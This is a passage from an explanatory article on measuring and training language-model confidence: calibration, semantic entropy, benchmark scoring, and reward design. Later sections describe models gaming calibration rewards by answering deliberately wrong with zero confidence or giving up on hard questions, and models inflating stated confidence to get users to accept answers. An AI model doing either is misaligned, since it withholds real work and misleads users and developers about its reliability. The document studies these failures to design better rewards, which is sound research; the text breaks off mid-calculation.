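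Kadavath and colleagues then had models judge their own free-form answers. After a model answered a question, they showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. The probability the model gave to "(A)" is called P(True). Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly stayed near 50%. With twenty examples, it became reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were right much more often than answers overall.

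Models judged their own answers less accurately than they judged answers from smaller models. One likely reason is that a model's own mistakes are answers it rates as plausible. Showing the model five of its sampled answers before asking about one of them helped, but it helped less with long answers such as programs and worked maths solutions.

### Why a text predictor might be calibrated about facts

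Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether a model's confidence in open-ended answers is calibrated, without asking the model to judge its answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 0.7.

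More than 650 evaluations tested models with up to 72 billion parameters on trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of maths problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, in a word or a sentence. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were calibrated about as well as large ones, so the less accurate models were also less confident.

The proposed explanation starts from the training loss. Suppose that a model is right only 60% of the time on questions where its confidence is 0.7. It could lower the combined probability of every wording of its favourite answer to 0.6 and scale up the rest. On those questions, the average loss would fall by

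0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023 nats

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any such improvement that is easy to learn. This assumption is plausible, but they can prove only weaker versions of it.

The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict its own answer before it starts writing. To make every wording of the answer "Paris" less likely, it has to change the probability of the first token, before it has settled on a wording. That is feasible for a question about a capital city but not for a maths problem that takes ten steps to solve. Base models that reasoned step by step on maths problems were badly calibrated. They were underconfident because the most common final answer was nearly always right but often appeared in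 only a modest share of the samples.

In a more direct test, the team trained small LoRA adapters to predict the distribution of the model's own answers from a maths question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict were better calibrated. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a developer could use it to guess where the share of a model's samples that give a particular answer is a reliable estimate of how likely that answer is to be correct.

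*Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025) reports that models that reason step by step tend to be better calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues found that such reasoning damages calibration, mainly in maths. Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues tested question answering, so the difference in tasks may explain part of the conflict.

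A well-calibrated model can still repeat misconceptions. If it answers 1,000 questions with a confidence of 0.95, about 50 answers will be wrong, possibly on the same questions that the web gets wrong. The explanation for good calibration applies only to questions that resemble the training text as a whole. Nakkiran and colleagues note that TruthfulQA's questions do not, because they were selected to attract false answers. Kadavath and colleagues' good results on TruthfulQA depended on showing the model the answer options. The explanation also requires training with a proper scoring rule, and many models tuned by reinforcement learning or on human preferences were overconfident.

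### Grouping answers by meaning

Farquhar and colleagues use a similar grouping to identify doubtful answers. Their target is what they call confabulation, a wrong answer that changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, for example, a model may answer KRAS G12C, which is correct, on one run and KRAS G12D on the next. They compute semantic entropy as follows:

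1. Draw ten answers to the question from one model.
2. Compare each answer with the first member of every existing group. If each entails the other, given the question, put the answer in that group. Otherwise, start a new group. A second language model judges entailment.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the totals so that they sum to one. If the model's probabilities are hidden, use each group's share of the ten answers.
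4. Compute −Σ P(c) ln P(c) over the groups c.

The table applies the version with shares to three invented sets of answers.

| Ten sampled answers | Entropy over exact strings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" (4), "It's Paris" (3), "The capital of France is Paris" (3) | 1.09 nats | 0 |
| "1648" (5), "1658" (3), "1668" (2) | 1.03 nats | 1.03 nats |
| "1658" (10), when the treaty dates from 1648 | 0 | 0 |

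Entropy over strings is slightly higher for the Paris question than for the second question, where the model is guessing between three dates. Semantic entropy is higher for the second question, as it should be.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of trivia, science and maths questions. They measured how well each score separated wrong answers from right ones, and averaged the results over all 30 combinations of model and question set.

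| Method | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread over meanings | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model's verdict on its own answer, with examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Spread over strings, corrected for length | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the model's final hidden state | 0.687 |

The test counted all wrong answers, including consistent errors that semantic entropy was not designed to detect. Semantic entropy performed steadily across model sizes, whereas P(True) seemed to improve with size, so P(True)'s disadvantage may be smaller in today's models.

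Grouping answers by mutual entailment can be too strict. The researchers asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1 October 1998 while others gave just 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly treated the answer as doubtful.

### A wrong answer ten times over

The third row of the worked example shows the method's main limitation, which is that ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero, just like ten identical right ones. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not address models that learned an error from their training data, or that systematically reason wrongly or mislead the user.

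Tomov and colleagues explain why consistency is nonetheless a useful sign of correctness on questions with one right answer. If a model's answers are widely spread, no answer has a high probability, including the right one. The reverse, that the right answer has a high probability when the model's answers are concentrated, holds only on average. Suppose that a model's average loss on such questions is 0.5 nats, and that its entropy is below 0.2 on 60% of them, which means that its favourite answer has a probability of about 0.95 or more. Each confident error then adds at least 3 nats to the total loss, which limits how many there can be. Their bound guarantees that at least 72% of the confident answers are right, but the rest could be wrong, and we can't tell which from the entropy.

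Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) go further in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, arguing that the mainstream methods make a category error by measuring a model's consistency and presenting the result as a guide to truth. They compared semantic entropy, P(True) and EigV, which estimates the number of distinct meanings from how similar the sampled answers are. They looked at the 10% of science questions that each method rated most uncertain for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their overlap figures imply that only about 24% of the questions selected by semantic entropy were also selected by EigV, and 15% by P(True). Random selection would give an overlap of 10%.

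This is a serious problem for anyone deciding which answers to check. It is more surprising for semantic entropy and EigV, which both measure spread of meaning. But it does not show that all three scores are uninformative, because they may detect different errors. The argument fits P(True) less well. Chen, Da and colleagues call it clustering because high and low scores occupy different regions of the model's internal states, but that would be true of almost any quantity the model computes from those states.

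A score of zero can miss other answers the model might give, because it is based on a limited number of samples. If a model's most likely answer has a probability of 0.9, ten draws will all agree 35% of the time. More draws would be more likely to reveal the other answers, but each draw requires generating another full answer. Comparing the answers also takes computation. If no two of ten answers have the same meaning, step 2 needs up to 90 entailment checks.

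### Questions with several right answers

A model asked to name one part of the fire triangle can correctly answer heat, fuel or oxygen. Tomov and colleagues found that the three appear in Wikipedia with frequencies of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. A model that matched these frequencies would have a semantic entropy of 1.1 nats, slightly more than the model guessing the treaty's date. The fire-triangle model would have nothing left to learn about the question, but semantic entropy mixes aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty. Tomov and colleagues prove that no score computed only from a model's distribution over answers can separate the two.

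They then built two test sets of questions with several answers, MAQA (468 questions) and AmbigQA (2,553 questions), and used Wikipedia frequencies as the true distribution. The table gives the range across six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The metric resembles AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5, but it measures how well each score ranks questions by the gap between the model's distribution and the true one.

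| Score | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement among three different models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Ensembles fail in the same way. If one member always answers heat, another fuel and the third oxygen, they disagree as much as possible, yet their average is almost exactly right. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the scores were even inversely related to the gap, so higher entropy went with a smaller gap.

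These results depend on treating text frequencies as the truth. If a user asks for one part of the fire triangle, a model that always answers "oxygen" has a large gap by this measure, even though its answer is correct. The near-random scores therefore do not show that semantic entropy fails to separate right from wrong answers on such questions.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares uncertainty scores for correct and incorrect answers directly and finds that the methods worked best when missing knowledge was the only source of uncertainty. When a question had many valid answers, correct answers got higher uncertainty scores and became harder to distinguish from wrong ones. Unclear questions lowered the scores instead. A model asked when "the treaty" was signed may always give the date of the most famous one, so its answers agree and the score stays low, although the best response would be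 a question about which treaty the user means.

A model can also be too consistent when its answers should vary. Hu and colleagues note that GPT-4o, asked for a random number between 1 and 10, may answer 7 more than 60% of the time. A uniformly random choice would have an entropy of 2.3 nats. The model's entropy is lower because it favors 7, not because it has better knowledge.

### How benchmarks reward short answers

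Computing an AUROC requires labeling each answer as right or wrong. Many benchmarks do this by measuring the answer's word overlap with a reference answer. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 on a common overlap measure, ROUGE-L (F1), because five of its six words are not in the reference. That is below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the benchmark labels this correct answer as wrong.

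*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows why this distorts comparisons between methods. Sequence probability rates long answers as more uncertain, and the overlap measure tends to mark them wrong, so the two agree because of the answer's length, not its correctness. Labelling errors that correlate with a method's scores can move it up or down the ranking, whereas random errors would only pull every method's AUROC towards 0.5.

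Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty methods under seven ways of labelling answers. One baseline used only answer length as its uncertainty score. It did about as well as serious methods under several overlap measures but came last when language models judged correctness. The language-model judges also agreed best with human raters on 450 sampled answers. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) cites this work and uses GPT-4.1 as its judge. Santilli and colleagues warn that a bias like the one in the overlap measures could return if one model both judges the answers and helps compute the uncertainty score.

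### Recent rankings

In the widest of these comparisons, Ou and colleagues tested 16 methods on direct answers to trivia, maths and programming problems. EigV and a related score called Deg, which measures how dissimilar the sampled answers are on average, ranked best overall across four small models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Plain sequence probability, which needs no extra samples, came next, followed by methods that ask the model to assess its own answer, including P(True).

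The overall rank averages seven measures and hides how close the methods are. These are some of the results for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on TriviaQA:

| Method | Extra answers sampled? | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deg | Yes | 0.699 | 0.50 |
| EigV | Yes | 0.699 | 0.50 |
| Semantic entropy | Yes | 0.699 | 0.66 |
| Perplexity of the answer | No | 0.710 | 0.74 |
| Sequence probability | No | 0.676 | 0.52 |
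| P(True) | No | 0.650 | 0.51 |

The three sampling methods separate right from wrong answers equally well, and perplexity matches them without the extra samples. Deg and EigV do better than semantic entropy here only on calibration error. That test is questionable for them because it requires converting their spread into a probability, and the choice of conversion affects the result.

Sampling looks more worthwhile in larger models. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored 0.80 to 0.91 across the three base models Tomov and colleagues tested, which have 8 to 14 billion parameters, while sequence probability scored 0.74 to 0.79. The advantage was smaller in the post-trained versions and disappeared in one of them. Ou and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model from late 2024, but no comparison here includes the leading models of 2026. Those models usually reason at length before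 answering, so each extra sample takes a lot of computation. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation for calibration also fails when models reason this way.

### Paragraphs and agents

Most of these tests use answers of a sentence or less. Two sampled paragraphs may cover different facts without contradicting each other, so comparing them whole would overstate the uncertainty. To avoid this, Farquhar and colleagues split 21 short biographies by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The researchers computed semantic entropy over those answers and the original claim, then averaged it over the questions.

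This method was better at finding false claims than either asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true or using a version of P(True), though P(True) did slightly better once the methods had rejected more than a fifth of the claims. The test was small, and the method requires generating many new answers, at least 21 for a biography with seven claims, the average here.

When agents carry out tasks in many steps, small errors in confidence can compound. If the steps are independent and all must succeed, a twenty-step task succeeds 67% of the time when each step is 98% reliable, but only 36% when each is 95% reliable. Hu and colleagues point out that an agent's decisions also change what it sees next. An overconfident agent may skip a search it needs and build a plan on the wrong answer, while an underconfident one wastes time looking up questions it could have answered directly.

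Semantic entropy has no obvious equivalent for an agent's whole task. Two runs may take different actions and both succeed, and an agent can't send the same payment ten times to see whether the results agree. A developer could sample ten proposals for the next action without carrying them out, but would learn little from their agreement about consequences several steps later. The closest test to an agent's work in these comparisons is Ou and colleagues' set of 164 short Python problems, each of which asks the model to write a single function.

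## Can a model be trained to state its confidence accurately?

Asking a model how sure it is takes a few extra tokens, whereas semantic entropy takes ten extra answers. It also works on commercial systems that hide their token probabilities, and an agent can estimate its chance of success before it starts a long task. But the model generates its stated confidence like any other text. Nothing in a network's design links the words "90% sure" to a 90% chance of being right, so training has to create that link.

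### What post-training did to confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of training models to state their confidence back to 2022, when Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to predict a confidence for a question and its answer, using measured accuracy as the training target. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that for models tuned on human preferences, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues reported in 2024 that the stated figures were still too high.

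By then, token probabilities had become a weaker alternative to stated confidence. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. The report's two calibration plots use the probabilities of the letters A to D, so they don't directly measure confidence expressed in words. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), who reprint the plots in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, suggest that reinforcement learning may pull the model away from optimizing the log score, which had kept it calibrated.

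Recent measurements of stated confidence vary enormously with the task.

| Task | Model | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling texts for social science | Claude Opus 5 | 0.07 |
| Labelling texts for social science | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07 |
| Answering questions as an agent | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0.16 |
| Solving open conjectures | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 0.51 |

The labelling figures are medians over several tasks, from *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026). The study's hypothesis was that Jev, a specialised model that returns a probability for each label, would be better calibrated than all 19 general language models tested. Jev's median error was 0.157, which was lower than the errors of 16 general models but not those of Opus 5, Fable 5.1 or Sonnet 5. Most general models were therefore much worse calibrated than the top two rows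 suggest.

The third row comes from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol stated 90% to 100% confidence in almost every answer. In one condition, its stated confidence averaged 98.5% over 123 answers, and 83% of them were right. A user could correct for a constant excess of 16 points, but could not tell from such uniform figures which answers were wrong. Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale.

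#### Betting on its own proofs

The conjectures come from *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* by Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026). They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to give a probability for each. After they removed problems that were already solved or had no clear true-or-false statement, 87 remained. The model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 of these, but it solved nine, with proofs checked in the Lean proof assistant.

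| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 38% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0% |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would have scored. The probabilities still carried some information, as the model solved 24% of the 17 problems rated 75% or higher and 7% of the rest. The AUROC was 0.71, but with only nine successes it could easily have come out quite different.

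The request may have caused some of the overconfidence. A model that has to name 100 problems it is at least 50% sure of solving might write 50% beside weak candidates to fill the list. The need to fill the list doesn't explain the results for the eight problems rated at 80–89%. Those ratings implied between six and seven solutions, but the model found three. Khaitan and colleagues report that it repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction for a full proof. The one problem it rated at 90% reduced to a set of inequalities that it could not prove.

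#### Comparisons with people

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 200 private multiple-choice questions, including some that only an eyewitness could answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores of 15 models, both 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. One volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105.

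The best models and the volunteer had similar Brier scores, but the score also rewards accuracy, and Gemini answered 82.7% of questions correctly while the volunteer answered 70.5%. If Gemini had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.143, so varying its confidence improved its score by 0.04. If the volunteer had stated 70.5% every time, the score would have been 0.208, so varying the confidence improved it by 0.10. By this measure, the volunteer was considerably better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though this is one person on one set of questions.

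The benchmark's finding about reasoning has the same problem. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues take as a sign that reasoning improves calibration. Greater accuracy could also explain the better scores. Damani and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which deeper reasoning sometimes made models more overconfident.

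People had a clearer advantage at judging their own accuracy in a larger comparison. In *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), models and specialists predicted the results of 405 recently published experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The models were right on 14% to 26% of questions and the specialists on about 20%. When models reported very high confidence and judged the outcome highly predictable without an experiment, they were right only about 20% of the time. Specialists were right on about 5% of the questions they judged infeasible to answer without running the experiment, and on about 80% of those they judged feasible. If every question fell into one of those two groups, their overall accuracy of 20% would mean that they judged only about a fifth of the questions feasible. A laboratory could have used these judgements to decide which of the specialists' predictions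 to act on, even though the specialists were no more accurate than the models on average.

### Why a model learns to guess

Suppose an exam gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is 10% sure of a date expects 0.1 points from guessing and zero from leaving a blank, so the student should always guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that language models are always scored this way. They found that nine of ten influential benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a fabrication.

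Developers choose training data and methods partly based on these scores. The incentive can be more direct in reinforcement learning, because the standard reward for training reasoning models is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

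| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy than the other model, but it gives nearly four times as many false answers. Deducting only a tenth of a point per error would reverse the ranking.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state the penalty in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model that is right with probability p then expects

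p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, and one with a 70% chance is worth −0.2, so the model should give the first and withhold the second. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9.

School exams have long penalized wrong answers, but telling the model the penalty is new. If the penalty isn't stated, benchmark designers have to guess how much users mind errors, and a model that answers rarely and one that answers often could each suit different users. When the prompt states the confidence threshold for answering, one model can be best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers.

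Models adjust when told the penalty for errors, but not enough. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA. With a 1-point penalty for each error, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 points per question and Grok 4 averaged 0.02 when the prompt omitted the penalty. When the prompt included an equivalent rule, their averages rose to 0.18 and 0.22. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero even though the prompt included the penalty, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

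They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. Without a stated penalty, this cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who watched only accuracy would reject it. When one point was deducted for each error, the safeguard raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28.

Hu and colleagues describe a dilemma in which teaching a model to say "I don't know" may lead it to withhold things it does know, while training it only on correct answers pushes it to guess. Users also learn from an abstention only that the model's confidence fell below some threshold. If the model instead stated its confidence as a number, each user could choose their own threshold.

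### Paying for an honest number

The obvious way to train a model to state its confidence accurately is to use a proper scoring rule as the reward. With the Brier score, a stated confidence of q gets a reward of −(1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. For any given answer, the expected reward is therefore highest when q is the probability the model actually assigns to that answer being right.

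The flaw is that the model also chooses the answer. Suppose its best answer has a 60% chance of being right. Giving that answer with an honest confidence of 0.6 earns, on average,

−(0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6²) = −0.24

A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns exactly 0. The model is perfectly calibrated in this case, because its confidence matches the answer's zero chance of being correct. Kalai and colleagues similarly note, in discussing calibration error as a benchmark, that a model that always answered falsely with 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

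Damani and colleagues add a reward of 1 for being right, so that the total is

1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one.

The honest 60% answer now earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 on average, and the deliberate error still earns 0. In general, an honest answer with probability p of being right earns p − p(1 − p) = p². This reward grows with p, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer and stating that answer's true probability.

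They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, where answering requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have reason for doubt. The model reasons, gives an answer, writes an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and states its confidence. The table compares the results with those of ordinary training for correctness, both on HotpotQA and on six question sets not used in training.

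| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Six other sets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for correctness and Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

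After training on correctness alone, accuracy and calibration error add up to 100% on both kinds of question, so the model was stating a confidence close to 100% almost every time. Its AUROC was 0.50, which means its confidence was no better than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Training with the Brier term left accuracy on HotpotQA about the same and nearly eliminated the calibration error.

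Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from the written analysis. Asking the model trained on correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the model trained with the Brier term skipped the analysis, its error was 0.09, and it used fewer than half as many tokens. When the model answered a question several times, weighting each vote by its stated confidence gave higher accuracy than a plain majority vote.

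On the unfamiliar sets, the error of 0.21 is the lowest in the table, but it is seven times the error on HotpotQA. A model with that error might report 80% confidence and be right 59% of the time. In a second experiment, on mathematics, the error was also lower on maths problems (0.10) than on other subjects (0.25). Adding a short round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning reduced the error on other subjects to 0.18, but accuracy on those subjects fell from 51% to 44%.

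### Getting questions wrong on purpose

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence "confidence reward hacking", and work out which rewards encourage it. Adding a correctness reward doesn't always prevent it. Suppose a developer doubles the Brier term to make calibration matter more. An honest answer with probability p of being correct then earns p − 2p(1 − p) on average. That is 0.12 at p = 0.6 but −0.08 at p = 0.4, while a deliberate error still earns 0. To maximize this reward, the model should try on questions it would probably get right and deliberately answer the rest wrong.

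For the general case, let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues prove that a scheme gives no incentive to cheat if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. f′(c)/(c − 1) and g′(c)/c are equal for every c between 0 and 1. Call their common value h(c).
2. h(c) is never positive.
3. As c approaches 0, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

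Conditions 1 and 2 make honest reporting the best strategy. A model that is right with probability p and states confidence c has an expected reward of p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c). Under condition 1, the slope of this expression with respect to c is (c − p)h(c). If h is negative, the expected reward rises until c reaches p and falls afterwards, so it is highest only when the model states its true probability of being right. Condition 3 rewards the model for becoming more accurate. An honest model's expected reward changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p), so it increases with accuracy as long as right answers are rewarded more than wrong ones at the same confidence. Since f never falls and g never rises as confidence grows, it is enough to check that f exceeds g near zero.

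Damani and colleagues' reward passes, because h is −2 throughout and right and wrong answers both get 0 at a confidence of 0. The Brier score alone fails condition 3, because at a confidence of 0 it gives −1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Doubling the Brier term fails in the same way. A reward for correctness alone passes only weakly. Its h is zero, so the stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, and the model can always say 100% without penalty. These results assume that the model acts only to maximize the reward.

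The theory also connects these rewards with the exam penalties. Imagine that a model states c once, and that a grader then enters it in many exams with different thresholds t, answering in each exam where t is below c and abstaining in the others. If an exam with threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), the total reward is

right answer: ∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − c)²

wrong answer: −∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = −c²

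which is correctness plus the Brier term again. Other weights give other safe rewards, and Tan and colleagues show that every safe reward has this form, up to a constant payment for each outcome. A developer who cares most about errors made at high confidence can give more weight to the exams with high thresholds.

#### What the models did

They trained three small models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and compared 13 reward schemes. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 (3B) on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, split by difficulty, and on the easy part of DeepMath, a set of maths problems.

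| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness and Brier term | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness and double Brier term | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0% |

When trained with the Brier score alone, the model learned to answer almost every question wrong. With the double Brier term, it lost 16% of its accuracy on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. Tan and colleagues worry more about this selective failure, because overall accuracy may still rise during training and hide the loss.

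The hacking did not always appear where the theory allows it. On BigMath, another set of maths problems, the double Brier term left accuracy almost unchanged, even on hard problems that the model got right only a third of the time. On DeepMath, the same reward made the model stop answering altogether. Tan and colleagues leave the reasons for the difference to future work.

Some of this behaviour is less harmful than the word "hacking" suggests. By the end of training, the model would sometimes answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A user might prefer that to a guess with a 30% chance of being right, and Kalai and colleagues' penalties are meant to encourage it. The double Brier term sets the same break-even point as an exam with t = 0.5. However, the developer never chose that threshold, and a confident-sounding falsehood labelled 0% earns the same reward as an admission of ignorance.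 A model that stops trying on hard problems also has no opportunity to get better at them.

Meeting the three conditions does not guarantee good results either, because they describe the best policy under a reward, and training may not find that policy. One scheme that meets them gives a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. An error stated with 99% confidence therefore loses 3.6 points, compared with 0.98 under Damani and colleagues' reward. The scheme produced good calibration on BigMath, but accuracy on easy DeepMath problems was only 33%.

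Some reward schemes of this kind penalize overconfidence more than equally large underconfidence, and others do the reverse. Models mostly erred in the direction that was penalized less, so a developer can choose a reward that makes a medical assistant somewhat too cautious rather than somewhat too bold.

### Questions nobody can mark

All of these rewards require a way to check whether the answer was right. This is easy for arithmetic and trivia, but people will often want a stated confidence on questions with no answer key, such as whether a long argument is sound or a plan will have side effects. A developer can train the model on questions with known answers and hope that it also reports its confidence honestly on questions without them.

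The evidence for this is indirect. Damani and colleagues found on six unfamiliar datasets that some calibration transfers from one subject to another, but much of it is lost. However, all six datasets have answer keys and consist mostly of short questions like those in the training set. Trivia is probably more similar to HotpotQA than to judging a research plan.

A model's stated confidence can be checked for consistency without an answer key. If only one answer to a question can be right, the model's confidences in its different answers should add up to no more than 1. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. On HotpotQA the sums clustered around 1. On other datasets they often exceeded 1 because the model was confident in contradictory answers, though less so than after ordinary training. A developer could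 run the same check on questions that nobody can mark. Passing would be weak evidence that the confidences are accurate, since a model that gives 0.9 to a wrong answer and 0.1 to the right one also passes.

A stronger test would use questions whose answers can't be checked when the model responds but can be checked later, such as conjectures and unpublished experimental results. A researcher could train one copy of a model with a calibration reward on ordinary questions and another on correctness alone, record both copies' confidence about experiments still in progress, and compare their calibration when the results arrive. If the first copy were no better calibrated, the training would have taught it only how often it gets ordinary questions right. Even if it did better, its confidence might be less reliable on questions that are never settled, because the ones that do get settled may be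 more clear-cut.

A developer could instead have human reviewers or another model mark the answers. The trained model will then learn to predict the marks. Suppose it is right 60% of the time on some kind of question, and reviewers accept every right answer and a fifth of the wrong ones. They will accept 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 68% of its answers. A reward that satisfies all three of Tan and colleagues' conditions will train the model to state 68% confidence rather than 60%, and the model will look perfectly calibrated when judged by the reviewers' marks.

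## What happens to stated confidence when the model gains from misreporting it?

Suppose a model says it is 95% sure that the obscure treaty was signed in 1658, when it was actually signed in 1648. The model may have learned the wrong date from its training text, in which case the report is an honest mistake. It may habitually state high confidence because training rewarded answers that sounded assured. Or it may state 95% to get the user to accept the answer, which serves its objective.

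The three reports read the same but call for different remedies. Better training data might correct the date, and a calibration reward might correct the habit, but neither removes the motive in the third case. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, call misleading output behavioural deception when it is a side effect of training, and strategic deception when the system selects it to advance an objective. To call a report strategic, they want evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and chose the output for that reason. The report cannot provide this evidence, but an experimenter can vary the incentive, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the stated confidence changes.

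A model can misreport its confidence by leaving out a doubt, but few existing tests cover such omissions. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 deception benchmarks and found that all of them test for false statements, while only 18% test for omission.

### The forecaster and the banquet hall

The same problem arises with human experts. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) imagines a mayor who asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain. If the chance is high enough, she will move a ceremony from the park to a rented banquet hall, whose owner is related to the forecaster. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster maximizes his expected score by reporting his true estimate, but this forecaster also gains if the ceremony moves, so he has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

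The size of the exaggeration follows from a short calculation. Let p be a model's true probability of being right and r the confidence it reports. The Brier score rewards accuracy, and the model also gains λ times r, perhaps because users accept confident answers more often. Its expected total is

−(r − p)² − p(1 − p) + λr

The slope with respect to r is −2(r − p) + λ, which is zero at

r = p + λ/2

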